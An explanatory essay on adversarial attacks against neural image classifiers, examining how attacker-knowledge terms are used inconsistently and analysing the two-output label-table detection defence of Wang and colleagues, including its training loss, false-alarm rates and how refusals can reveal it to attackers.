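# Black-box and grey-box attackers of image classifiers: what an attacker who does not know of a defence can guarantee

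## How adversarial examples work and how a second output can expose them

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and an attacker can make them return a wrong label by altering a picture very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Szegedy and co-workers described the effect in 2013, and researchers have proposed defences ever since. Some defences are designed to return the right label despite the alteration, while others are designed only to detect the tampering so that the system can refuse the picture.

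One defence gives the network a second output and refuses any picture whose two outputs do not form a pair listed in a hidden table. An attacker who does not know about the second output will target only the first. How much this ignorance helps the defender depends on how attacks find adversarial pictures.

### Logits and labels

For a picture x, the network computes one real number for each class, called the logit of that class. Z(x) denotes the list of logits. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing the result by the sum of these powers over all classes. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit because the softmax preserves the order of the logits.

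Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the logits 4 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for truck. The softmax converts these to probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%, so the network labels the picture "cat". An attacker who wants the label "dog" has to close the gap of 1 between the cat and dog logits and can ignore the truck logit.

Most experiments in this field use one of three image datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Defences often appear to work better on MNIST than on the other two.

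### How small a change has to be

An attack that should change a picture only slightly needs a way to measure the change. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) list the three distances in common use. L₀ counts the pixels that differ between the original and the altered picture. L₂ is the straight-line distance between the two, which stays small when many pixels each change a little. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. None of them matches human perception perfectly, and Carlini and Wagner do not say which is best. An attack either keeps the distance under a fixed limit, usually written ε, or makes it as small as it can.

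The limit on how much an attacker changes each pixel can be very tight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, gave to a photograph by moving each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's own numerical scale, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Their explanation starts from a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixels. If an attacker shifts each of n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 separate values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave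 linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

### How an attack searches

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the label t that the attacker chose in advance.

An attacker who has the network's weights can search for either kind of picture in much the way that engineers train the network, except that he changes the picture and keeps the weights fixed. He writes down a loss, a formula whose value falls as the picture gets closer to what he wants. For a targeted attack, a natural choice is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, which is positive while some other class leads and negative once t leads. He then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. He changes the pixels slightly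 in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process from the new picture, staying within the distance limit.

The gradient measures only how changes to the pixels affect the loss the attacker wrote. If the network computes another output from the same picture, that output will also change with the pixels, but the search does not push it towards a chosen value or keep it constant.

Four attacks of this type come up again and again:

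- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss for the correct label.
- Iterated gradient sign, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes many small steps of that kind and trims the picture after each one so that no pixel strays more than ε from the original.
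- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, is untargeted: it treats the boundaries between labels as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from Carlini and Wagner in 2016, is targeted and minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a loss on the logits, with a setting κ (kappa) for how clearly the target label must win.

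Evaluations of defences sometimes add a fifth, JSMA, which alters a small number of influential pixels and leaves the rest alone.

The setting κ deserves a closer look, because results for defences vary a good deal with it. The Carlini-Wagner loss is

max( largest logit other than t's − logit of t, −κ ).

With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the logit of t equals the largest other logit. The attack also penalises the size of the change, so it produces an image that is only just classified as t. With κ = 20, the loss keeps falling until the logit of t exceeds the largest other logit by 20, which requires a larger change to the image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) calls the results low-confidence and high-confidence adversarial examples, respectively.

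Kurakin and colleagues point out that none of the methods they describe guarantees a wrong label. Forcing a particular wrong label is harder still, as Carlini and Wagner's 2016 experiments on MNIST show. Their L₂ attack succeeded every time, but it needed an average change of 1.36 to reach whichever wrong label was easiest, 1.76 for a wrong label picked at random and 2.60 for the hardest. Fast gradient sign reached the easiest label every time, a random one in 42% of attempts and the hardest one never. So the claim that an attacker can force any label on an undefended network is fair only for a strong attack.

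An attacker who has the network can run his finished image through it to see whether the attack worked, but he can check only the outputs he knows about.

### Substitute models and transfer

All of this requires the gradient, which an attacker who cannot see inside the network cannot compute. Such an attacker usually trains a substitute model, attacks it with full access to its weights, and submits the resulting image to the real target. If the target also misclassifies the image, the adversarial example has transferred.

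Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker needs only a few pictures and the ability to query the target for labels. He starts with, say, ten pictures of each digit, gets the target's labels for them and trains a substitute on the results. He then makes a new picture from each existing one by shifting it in a direction in which the substitute's output is changing, gets the target's labels for the new pictures and trains again. Each round doubles the collection and concentrates the queries where the target's labels are likely to switch. When Papernot and colleagues made the new pictures with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the untargeted adversarial examples made using such a substitute, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified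 96.19% and 88.94%.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. Much of the spread comes from what counts as success. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all labelled correctly, made adversarial examples on one network and tried them on the others. With untargeted examples from an optimisation attack, the second network correctly labelled only 5% to 39% of the pictures. The changes were fairly large, with a root mean square of about 23 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and examples with changes below 2 transferred poorly.

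Targeted examples from the same kinds of attack also fooled the network they were made on, but they almost never produced the chosen label on another one. This is probably because a wrong label only requires pushing the picture across some boundary, while a chosen label requires moving it into one particular region, and the second network's regions lie in somewhat different places. Liu and colleagues made a large share of target labels transfer by attacking several networks at once, but *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that only 18% of the targeted examples from this method transferred to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service.

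Raising κ is another way to improve transfer. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and found that the transfer rate rose steadily from κ = 0 to κ = 20, levelling off near 100%. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, a defence popular at the time, they needed κ = 40 to get the same result. An image that gets its label by a wide margin on one model can evidently lose some of that margin on another and still keep the label.

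Published transfer rates still need to be compared with care. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, say that the field lacks a standard framework for evaluating transfer attacks, which may bias existing assessments.

### The two-output check

An attacker can defeat an ordinary classifier by forcing its label. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training*, proposed a network in which forcing the main label is not enough. It keeps its usual logits Z, the main output, and adds a second set of logits Z′, the check output. In the basic design, both come from the same last hidden layer. A label table m, called the Classmap in the paper, gives the check label m(t) that must accompany each main label t. The system accepts a picture only if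 its two labels match according to the table, and then reports the main label.

Suppose the table pairs "cat" with "truck". The defender has trained the network so that a genuine photograph of a cat gives "cat" on the main output and "truck" on the check output. The second label works like a password rather than a description of the photograph. Now an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until the main output gives "cat". The system accepts the picture as a cat only if the check output gives "truck". If it gives any other label, such as "dog" or "ship", the pair is not in the table and the system rejects the picture.

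The attacker's loss only requires the main label to be t, but the defence also requires the check label to be m(t) before it accepts an input. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore argue that an attacker who does not know of the defence "cannot guarantee" that the check output will match the table.

This seems right, but an attacker who cannot guarantee a match may still get one, perhaps often, if the changes that push the main output towards "cat" also tend to push the check output towards "truck". Liu and colleagues found that an attacker's chosen label rarely appears on a network the attacker did not attack, which gives the defender some encouragement. The analogy is loose, though, because their networks were separate, while the two outputs of this defence share nearly all their layers, and a change that alters what the shared layers compute will reach both. One has to measure how often the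 check catches the attacker.

The answer also depends on what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker does not know that the check exists, but may know everything else about the network, including the weights behind its main output. A partly informed attacker knows that the check exists but lacks the label table. A fully informed attacker knows the network, the check and the table, and can combine both conditions in a single loss. This division roughly follows the zero-, limited- and perfect-knowledge adversaries that Carlini and Wagner used in 2017, and avoids the terms "black-box" and "grey-box", which authors use in conflicting ways. Carlini and Wagner regard the unaware attacker as the weakest of the three and think any detector should catch him easily. They tried such attacks on ten published detectors and found that six were much less effective than people had believed.

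## Stating what the attacker knows

Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker who does not know of their check cannot guarantee a matching pair. Testing this requires experiments on such an attacker, but the names authors give their attackers do not reliably identify one. "White-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" are supposed to range from an attacker who sees everything to one who sees almost nothing, but authors use them to describe both how much of the network the attacker can see and how much he knows about the defence around it.

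### What "black-box" and "grey-box" leave open

Some definitions of what the attacker knows leave out the defence. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, defines white-box, black-box and grey-box attackers by their access to the model. The white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights, and the black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. The grey-box attacker has something in between, such as the architecture without the weights, or data similar to the training data. These definitions work well enough for attacks on undefended networks, but they do not specify whether the attacker expects a defence.

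Papers that propose defences usually define the attacker partly by what they know about the defence. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence that tries to rebuild each picture from the features the classifier has extracted from it, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of tampering. The paper's grey-box attacker knows the undefended classifier but does not know that any defence is in place.

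*Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (Vacanti and Van Looveren, 2020) uses "grey-box" in nearly the same way. Its detector passes the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, and compares the classifier's predictions before and after. The grey-box attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, including its weights and gradients, but not of the defence mechanism. This definition could also cover an attacker who knows that a detector exists but not how it works. The experiments suggest that the attacker does not know of the detector at all, since only the white-box attacks take the autoencoder into account.

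*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) calls the same attacker "black-box". It studies defences that compress and decompress a picture before classifying it, in the hope of removing the adversarial changes. Its black-box attacker does not know that the defence exists but may use the classifier's gradients, which an outsider could not compute. Its grey-box attacker knows of the defence and can run pictures through it, but cannot compute gradients through it. The grey-box results in the two papers therefore concern different attackers, because DAFAR's grey-box attacker does not know that the defence exists.

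Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, also call the unaware attacker "black-box". Their defence pairs the classifier with a second one that they train to rely on different features. Both they and Räber and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper for their threat models. That paper took its zero-, limited- and perfect-knowledge adversaries from earlier work by Biggio and co-workers, and used "black-box" for the limited-knowledge one. This attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, and lacks only the trained detector and the exact training data. The meaning of "black-box" therefore changed somewhere between the 2017 paper and the two that cite it, from an attacker who knows of the defence to one who does not.

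*Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) uses a still stricter definition, in which a black-box attacker knows nothing about the model, including whether it has a defence, and can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Its grey-box attacker has "some degree" of knowledge, which could mean almost any amount.

The claim that a detector withstands black-box attacks is nearly meaningless unless the paper defines "black-box". The attacker might lack the classifier's weights and not suspect that there is a detector, have all the weights but still not suspect one, or know the detector well but have no copy of it.

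### The knowledge grid

It is clearer to state separately what the attacker knows about the model and what he knows about the defence.

The attacker may only be able to query the model, or he may have a substitute for it or its full weights. If he can only query it, he sees what the system returns for the pictures he sends, which may be only a label or a full list of probabilities. He may also be unaware of the defence, partly informed about it or fully informed, as defined earlier. For other defences, these terms refer to whatever secret the defence may have in place of the label table.

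Most published attackers fit into this grid. For instance, the black-box attacker of Wang and colleagues trains a substitute model on the same data as the target and knows nothing about the defence.

| Knowledge of the model | Unaware | Partly informed | Fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | "Black-box" in Meymani and Razavi-Far | | |
| Substitute | "Black-box" in Wang and colleagues | "Limited-knowledge" in Carlini and Wagner, where one network both classifies and detects | |
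| Full weights | "Zero-knowledge" in Carlini and Wagner; "grey-box" in Liu and colleagues (DAFAR) and in Vacanti and Van Looveren; "black-box" in Räber and colleagues and in Alam and colleagues | "Limited-knowledge" in Carlini and Wagner, where the detector is a separate model; "grey-box" in Räber and colleagues | "Perfect-knowledge" in Carlini and Wagner; "white-box" in the papers on defences |

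The limited-knowledge adversary appears twice because Carlini and Wagner treat two kinds of detector differently. If the detector is a separate model, they give the attacker the classifier's weights and withhold the detector. If one network both classifies and detects, the weights for the two tasks can't be cleanly separated, so they withhold all of them and the attacker has to train a substitute for the whole network. The two-output network is of this second kind because its outputs share nearly all their layers. A partly informed attacker who has its weights is therefore better equipped than the limited-knowledge adversary Carlini and Wagner would have used against it.

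The empty cells on the right would describe an attacker who has the label table but not the network. None of these definitions covers this attacker, and "fully informed" without qualification means an attacker who has both the label table and the weights.

The first two rows do not strictly rank attackers from weaker to stronger. Papernot and colleagues built their substitutes by querying the target, whereas an attacker who has the training data can build one without queries. Without queries, however, he cannot find out in advance whether the real system will accept his picture, which matters a good deal when the system has a check. A description of an attacker should therefore also state whether he can query the defended system, and how often.

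#### Which results carry over

The grid helps show when a result for one attacker applies to another. Let S(r, c) be the highest undetected success rate an attacker can reach with model knowledge r and defence knowledge c. An attacker can ignore anything new he learns, so S cannot fall when he learns about the defence, or when he gains the weights while keeping everything he already had.

Carlini and Wagner rely on this to decide which tests to run. If an attacker unaware of the detector can get past it, so can any attacker who knows more, and further tests would add little. If an attacker with perfect knowledge fails, one with limited knowledge will fail too. The limited-knowledge test is therefore worth running only when the unaware attacker fails and the attacker with perfect knowledge succeeds. A detector that catches every unaware attacker could still miss all those who know about it.

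Some cells cannot be ranked on a single scale from black-box to white-box. An attacker who has the full weights but is unaware of the defence can produce the main label he wants almost at will, but he does nothing to get past the check. A partly informed attacker who can only send queries has much more trouble producing the label, but he knows to keep trying until the system accepts a picture. Which of them does better depends on the defence and on the number of tries.

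This concerns the best attack available in a cell, but an experiment measures only the attack that somebody ran, which can be much weaker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of gradient masking, in which a defence spoils the gradients that the usual attacks depend on without removing the adversarial images. An attacker who knows this can recover useful gradients by querying the system for labels or by writing a different loss. When an attacker with full weights does worse in a table of results than one with a substitute, the likely explanation is a badly chosen attack, because the attacker with the weights could also have trained a substitute.

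### How the grey-box attacker changed in Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues proposed the two-output check in a 2018 paper, which they revised in 2020. In the 2018 version, the grey-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights but does not know of the defence, as in DAFAR. They call an attacker who knows both the network and the defence "nearly-white-box".

The 2020 version defines the grey-box attacker as someone who knows the network and the defence method, lacking only the defence's parameters. This moves the attacker from unaware to partly informed on the grid.

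The rest of the text does not reflect this change. The passage with the "cannot guarantee" argument still begins with the statement that in the grey-box setting "the attacker does not know the existence of the defence", but under the new definition he does know. The argument needs the old definition because it depends on the attacker's loss omitting Z′. A partly informed attacker has good reason to include Z′, and his only difficulty is not knowing which check label to aim for.

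The experiments bring in yet another attacker. Under the heading of grey-box attacks, the 2020 version gives the rate at which the Carlini-Wagner attack finds adversarial examples, tried on 100 MNIST images at each of several values of κ between 0 and 40. For this test Wang and colleagues have the attacker minimise a weighted sum of two losses,

η₁ L₁(Z(x), t) + η₂ L₂(Z′(x), t′),

where the first term pushes the main output towards t, the second pushes the check output towards t′, and the weights η₁ and η₂ are his to set. The labels t and t′ have to form a pair in the label table, so he cannot even write down the second term without knowing the table. Wang and colleagues assume that he has worked it out by feeding a large number of adversarial examples through the protected model, and they concede that this is a very strong assumption even in the grey-box setting. He is a fully informed attacker.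 In 2018 they had presented the same experiment, with the same numbers, as a test of the nearly-white-box attacker, which was the better name for him.

The 2020 version tests an unaware attacker with full weights, but under the name "worst case of black-box settings". Wang and colleagues gave the attacker a substitute with exactly the same parameters as the defended classifier, without the check output, and used it to make Carlini-Wagner examples. Such a substitute is the network itself, so on the grid this attacker has full weights. Elsewhere in that version they write that they evaluated detection in the grey-box setting, which looks like a remnant of the older terms.

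In the 2020 version of the paper, the figures that test the "cannot guarantee" argument are among the black-box results. The grey-box figures are for an attacker who knows the label table, so a reader who uses them to check the argument will have the wrong figures.

An unaware attacker with full weights may also not make sense for this defence. In the basic design, a leaked copy of the network could lack the check output. This is harder to imagine in the complete design, where Wang and colleagues multiply the main logits by values computed from the check logits, and the system takes its label from the product. Anyone who wants to reproduce that label has to compute Z′, even if he does not understand what it is for. DAFAR's feedback network and the autoencoder of Vacanti and Van Looveren are attached to an unchanged classifier, so an attacker could more plausibly have the classifier without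 them.

### When a defender may assume ignorance

Cryptographers have long followed a rule, which August Kerckhoffs published in 1883, that the designer of a cipher should assume the enemy knows how it works and rely only on the secrecy of the key. The opposite policy is called "security through obscurity".

Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to adversarial examples. They think it unreasonable to assume a defender can keep the defence algorithm secret, even when the attacker has no access to the model. They allow a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it with queries. The label table is the natural candidate for such a secret in the two-output check.

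They let a defender choose a row of the grid, provided he states it, but not the column for attackers unaware of the defence. For example, a spam filter whose attacker cannot reach the model may reasonably be tested differently from a self-driving car in the worst case. They see "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and regard resistance to him as the bare minimum. They add that Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in 2017 only to show that some defences failed even against him. Carlini and Wagner now regret not having said so clearly, and discourage others from citing their paper in support of that threat model. Alam et al. and Räber et al. have since cited it for their threat models, though both also test attackers who know of the defence.

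In the DAFAR paper, Liu and colleagues concentrate instead on the unaware attacker, because confidentiality and product packaging make it difficult for an attacker to obtain all the information about a model and its defences in real software.

This is a fair point about products, but it does not seem to support the attacker they chose. Packaging that hides the detector should also hide the classifier, but their attacker has the classifier and does not know the detector exists. This could happen if a company built on a public network and added a private detector, and Wang and colleagues note that many applications rely on a few well-known models. But a defender who relies on this particular situation should argue that it applies to him. An attacker who lacks some of the information about a defence may also still know that there is one, so the difficulty of obtaining all the information is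 a reason to study the partly informed attacker.

An attacker who is unsure whether a defence is in use can also guess, and prepare for a common type as a precaution. DAFAR and the two-output check are both published, so a company can conceal only whether it uses them. Preparing for a defence may require only a slightly larger change to the image. In one of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined, the defender retrains the network with an extra class for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner, with full access to the retrained network, still succeeded every time, and the average L₂ change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Such a precaution would work less well against a defence that depends on a real secret, since the attacker would still have to find the secret.

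Defensive distillation shows that an attacker sometimes needs to know little about a defence to defeat it. The defender trains the network with a softmax that first divides the logits by a number called the temperature, then removes the temperature when deploying the network. The gradients through the softmax nearly vanish, and attacks that depend on them fail. Wang and colleagues explain that an attacker who realises the network is distilled can put a temperature back and attack as before. The Carlini-Wagner attack works without this knowledge because it uses the logits and so avoids the softmax. The defence therefore depended on attackers not knowing about it and not having a better general-purpose attack.

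Researchers mostly assume, rather than measure, how much real attackers know. Meymani and Razavi-Far write that real-world adversaries cannot get white-box access, which makes white-box attackers more suitable for research and testing. They then test their own defence against white-box attacks. Wang and colleagues suppose that service providers normally protect their models well, but allow that a model may leak together with its defence. Such assumptions may be correct about access to weights, but they are much less informative about whether an attacker suspects a check, since suspecting one requires no access to the model.

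What to assume about the attacker's knowledge also depends on the purpose of the test. Carlini and colleagues list three reasons for studying adversarial examples: to stop real attackers, to find out how badly a system can fail, and to measure how far machine vision still is from human vision. DAFAR's argument applies only to the first. Someone who wants to know how badly a network can perform on slightly altered images gains nothing by assuming an uninformed attacker.

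The assumption that an attacker does not know of the defence is probably best treated as a claim about a particular group of attackers over a limited time. It could well be true of someone who reuses images made for a different system or who gets only one attempt, but it is much less safe for someone who can try again.

### What a refusal tells the attacker

An attacker who does not know about the check at first may discover it by using the system. A system with a two-output check sometimes returns no label, whereas an ordinary classifier with ten classes returns one of ten labels for every picture, however strange.

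Suppose the attacker has altered a photograph of a dog until his copy of the network labels it "cat". He submits it and the system refuses it. He then submits the original photograph, and the system accepts it as a dog. From these two queries, he can tell that something other than the classifier's label decides whether a picture is accepted, and that his alteration probably caused the refusal. He can learn more by blending the two pictures in various proportions and seeing where the refusals begin.

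The attacker may not need an adversarial example to discover the check, because it also refuses some ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 3.92% on CIFAR-10. If the false alarms are independent, someone who submits 100 ordinary pictures has about a 98% chance of at least one refusal. On MNIST, where the rate is 0.09%, the chance is about 9% with 100 pictures and 59% with 1,000. Regular customers of a busy service would learn of the check within days.

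After a refusal, the attacker no longer has grounds to believe that the classifier works alone, so he is now partly informed on the grid. He still does not know how the check works, and might attribute the refusal to a filter for damaged files or to an entirely different kind of detector. Each further acceptance or refusal gives him a little more information.

Other designs reveal less to an attacker. Vacanti and Van Looveren's system can return a label for a suspicious picture instead of refusing it, using the label that the classifier gives to the autoencoder's reconstruction. The compression defences that Räber and colleagues study have no detector and label every picture. DAFAR, however, discards the pictures it flags.

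The defender of a two-output check could also try to hide refusals, but each option has a drawback. If the system returns the main label and silently alerts an operator, the attacker gets the label he wanted until the operator steps in. If it returns some other label, honest users get a wrong answer on every false alarm.

An attacker who has the network's weights may notice even a silent check. He can compute the label his picture should get, so when the system keeps returning a different one, he will suspect that it contains something his copy does not. An attacker with a substitute model expects most of his targeted examples to fail anyway, so he would have much less reason to suspect a check.

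## Building a check from two outputs and a label table

A two-output check is only useful if the network's two labels match on ordinary pictures and differ on altered ones. To achieve this, Wang and colleagues first attack an undefended network to see which classes it confuses, and turn the results into a label table. They then use the table to train the two-output network.

### From confusions to a label table

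Wang and colleagues build the table with untargeted FGSM because they need many adversarial examples and FGSM requires only one gradient per picture. When they attacked 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures this way, the confusions were roughly symmetric. If the network often mistook altered pictures of one class for a second, it also tended to mistake altered pictures of the second for the first.

The 2020 version of the paper summarises the confusions of each class i in a vector p_i, the average of the network's softmax outputs over all the adversarial examples made from pictures of class i. Its j-th entry is the average probability that the network gives to class j for these examples. The check label m(i) is the class with the smallest entry, which is the class that the network is least likely to mistake an altered picture of class i for.

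Suppose a defender attacks 1,000 pictures from each of four classes. The defender can count the labels the network returns, which is simpler than averaging probabilities and serves the same purpose here.

| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "ship" | Labelled "truck" | Check label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 120 | 690 | 130 | 60 | truck |
| Dog | 710 | 110 | 50 | 130 | ship |
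| Ship | 90 | 40 | 150 | 720 | dog |
| Truck | 50 | 100 | 700 | 150 | cat |

The formula in the 2018 version instead picks the most likely wrong label, which would pair cat with dog and ship with truck. This was probably a mistake, since the same version describes the pairs as the "most impossible" misclassifications.

Wang and colleagues prefer the rarest mistake because an attacker has to change a picture more to reach a class that the network seldom confuses with the true one. If the main output labels an altered picture of a dog "cat", the attacker would need the check output to be "dog" under the 2018 formula, which seems easy to achieve, but "truck" under the 2020 formula.

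This reasoning fails because "truck" does not mean the same thing on both outputs. The check output has its own weights, and the defender trains it to give "truck" for pictures of cats and "cat" for pictures of trucks. If the defender swapped two label names both in the table and on the check output, training would proceed exactly as before, and the system would accept and refuse the same pictures. So in the basic design, the choice between the two formulas makes no difference to an attacker who is unaware of the check, provided that no two classes share a check label.

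Neither formula prevents two classes from sharing a check label. If the network had labelled 130 of the altered dogs "ship" and 50 "truck", instead of the reverse, the check label for dogs would also be "truck". An attacker who turned a dog into a "cat" would then need "truck" on the check output, which is the label the original photograph already gave. The 2020 formula may be quite prone to this, because similar classes are likely to have the same rarest mistake. Similar classes are also the easiest for an attacker to turn into one another. A defender could avoid the problem by drawing a one-to-one table at random, which would also be harder to guess. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the detection rate depends on the quality of the table, which in turn depends on the attack used to build it.

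### Training the check output

The last hidden layer of the network produces 512 numbers for each picture. The main output computes ten weighted sums of these numbers, one logit per class. The check output computes ten more with its own weights, which adds only 5,130 parameters.

The training loss uses the cross-entropy J, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that an output gives to a chosen label. It is close to zero when the output is nearly certain of that label and grows as the probability falls. For an ordinary picture x with true label y, and an FGSM-altered version x_adv, the loss is

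0.4 J(Z(x), y) + 0.4 J(Z(x_adv), y) + 0.2 × ½ [ J(Z′(x), m(y)) − J(Z′(x_adv), m(y)) ].

The first two terms train the main output to give the true label for both the ordinary and the altered picture. This is adversarial training, which is often used as a defence by itself. The terms in the bracket train the check output to give m(y) for the ordinary picture and, because of the minus sign, to avoid m(y) for the altered one.

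Without the subtracted part, the check could be useless, because training could reduce the check output's share of the loss by making it a copy of the main output with the labels renamed. Its "truck" logit would equal the main "cat" logit, for example, and so on for the other labels. The two labels would then match on every picture, and the system would never refuse anything.

The subtracted part discourages such a copy. If the check output gives m(y) a probability of 0.9 for both the ordinary picture and the altered one, both parts of the bracket are 0.105 and they cancel. If the probability for the altered picture falls to 0.01, the bracket becomes 0.105 − 4.605 = −4.5, so the network lowers its loss by telling the two pictures apart.

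The check is easier to understand with a table that pairs every label with itself. Against an unaware attacker, this table works as well as any other one-to-one table. The defender trains the main classifier to label both ordinary and altered pictures correctly, and trains a second, the check classifier, to label ordinary pictures correctly and altered ones incorrectly. Disagreement between the two is a sign of tampering.

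Both outputs are computed from the same 512 numbers, so they can disagree in this way only if those numbers contain some trace of the alteration. FGSM changes almost every pixel by the same amount, which probably leaves quite a distinctive trace. Experiments are needed to find out whether the network also learns to detect the traces of other attacks.

The loss is also flawed because it steers the check output away from m(y), the check label of the true class, whereas an attacker who wants the label t gets through if the check output gives m(t). For a dog altered to look like a cat, training discourages "ship" on the check output, but the label that would let the picture through is "truck". The loss treats all labels other than "ship" equally. With only two classes it would be harmful, because a check output that avoids one label has to give the other, which is the one the attacker needs.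 A more direct way to catch him would be to penalise the check label that matches the main output's wrong answer.

### Accepting or refusing a picture

In symbols, the system accepts a picture x if

label from Z′(x) = m( label from Z(x) ).

The complete design applies the same rule to the multiplied main logits, which come from a component called the gradient lock unit.

In the four-class example, suppose a photograph of a dog gets the main label "dog" and the check label "ship". The table pairs these, so the system accepts the photograph. An attacker now alters it and gets these logits:

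| | cat | dog | ship | truck | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main output | 5.1 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | cat |
| Check output | −0.5 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | ship |

The attacker has the main label he wanted, but the label table pairs "cat" with "truck" and the check output's label is still "ship", so the system refuses the picture. The check output's "truck" logit was only 0.7 below its "ship" logit. If "truck" had scored higher, the system would have accepted the dog as a cat.

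The rule does not use these margins, so it is simple and the defender does not have to choose a threshold. However, he also has no easy way to catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms.

### What the check costs on ordinary pictures

On MNIST, Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.4% both with and without the defence. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowers accuracy from 78.6% to 76.5%. These accuracy figures do not include false alarms, which occur at rates of 0.09% on MNIST and 3.92% on CIFAR-10.

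The accuracy figures with the defence count only the ordinary pictures that pass the check. On CIFAR-10, 96.08% of pictures pass, and the system classifies 76.5% of those correctly. If a refusal counts as a failure, its accuracy is 73.5%, so the defence lowers accuracy by about 5 percentage points rather than 2. On MNIST the drop is still only about 0.1 points. The accuracies without the defence, 99.4% on MNIST and 78.6% on CIFAR-10, may not be entirely reliable, because Wang and colleagues give the same figures for the substitute networks in their attacks, even though those networks have a different architecture. This could be a coincidence, or they may have reported one pair of figures twice.

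A false-alarm rate of 3.92% is a serious burden if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 pictures are adversarial. The system would refuse about 3,900 ordinary pictures and at most 100 adversarial ones, so at least 97% of its refusals would be false alarms. An operator who had to examine each refusal by hand would soon be tempted to switch the check off.

The same figures show that when the main output mislabels an ordinary picture, the check output usually makes the corresponding mistake. If the main output takes an unaltered dog for a cat, for example, the check output usually gives "truck". Among the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures that the system accepts, 23.5% have the wrong main label, which is 22.6% of all the ordinary pictures. Each of these has a check label that matches the wrong main label, so the check missed the mistake. Even if every refused picture also had a wrong main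 label, the check would still have missed at least 85% of the main output's mistakes.

This is a little worrying for a defence that relies on the two outputs disagreeing. Adversarial examples may behave differently, since the defender trains the outputs to disagree on them, but the check apparently gets most of its power from this training and little from having a second output.

### Other checks that compare two predictions

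Many other detectors compare two or more predictions. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) calls this approach "prediction inconsistency" and explains that it works because one adversarial example may not fool every model. Most such detectors have no label table and only check whether the predictions agree. Their results are still relevant to the basic two-output design, because a one-to-one table makes no difference to an unaware attacker there. These results mainly help determine how different the second prediction needs to be from the first.

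#### A second classifier

*Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate auxiliary model. The detector looks up the probability that the auxiliary model gives to the main model's label, and treats the picture as adversarial if that probability is low.

They tried several auxiliary models on CIFAR-10 pictures that an attack had altered so that the main model, a convolutional network called VGG19, labelled them "airplane". An ordinary ResNet34, also a convolutional network, gave "airplane" a high probability too, so it would have been a poor check. An adversarially trained ResNet34 gave "airplane" a low probability, as did two models of a different kind, a vision transformer and CLIP, which learns from images and their captions.

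With suitable auxiliary models, the detector reached an average AUC of 99.29% on CIFAR-10. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

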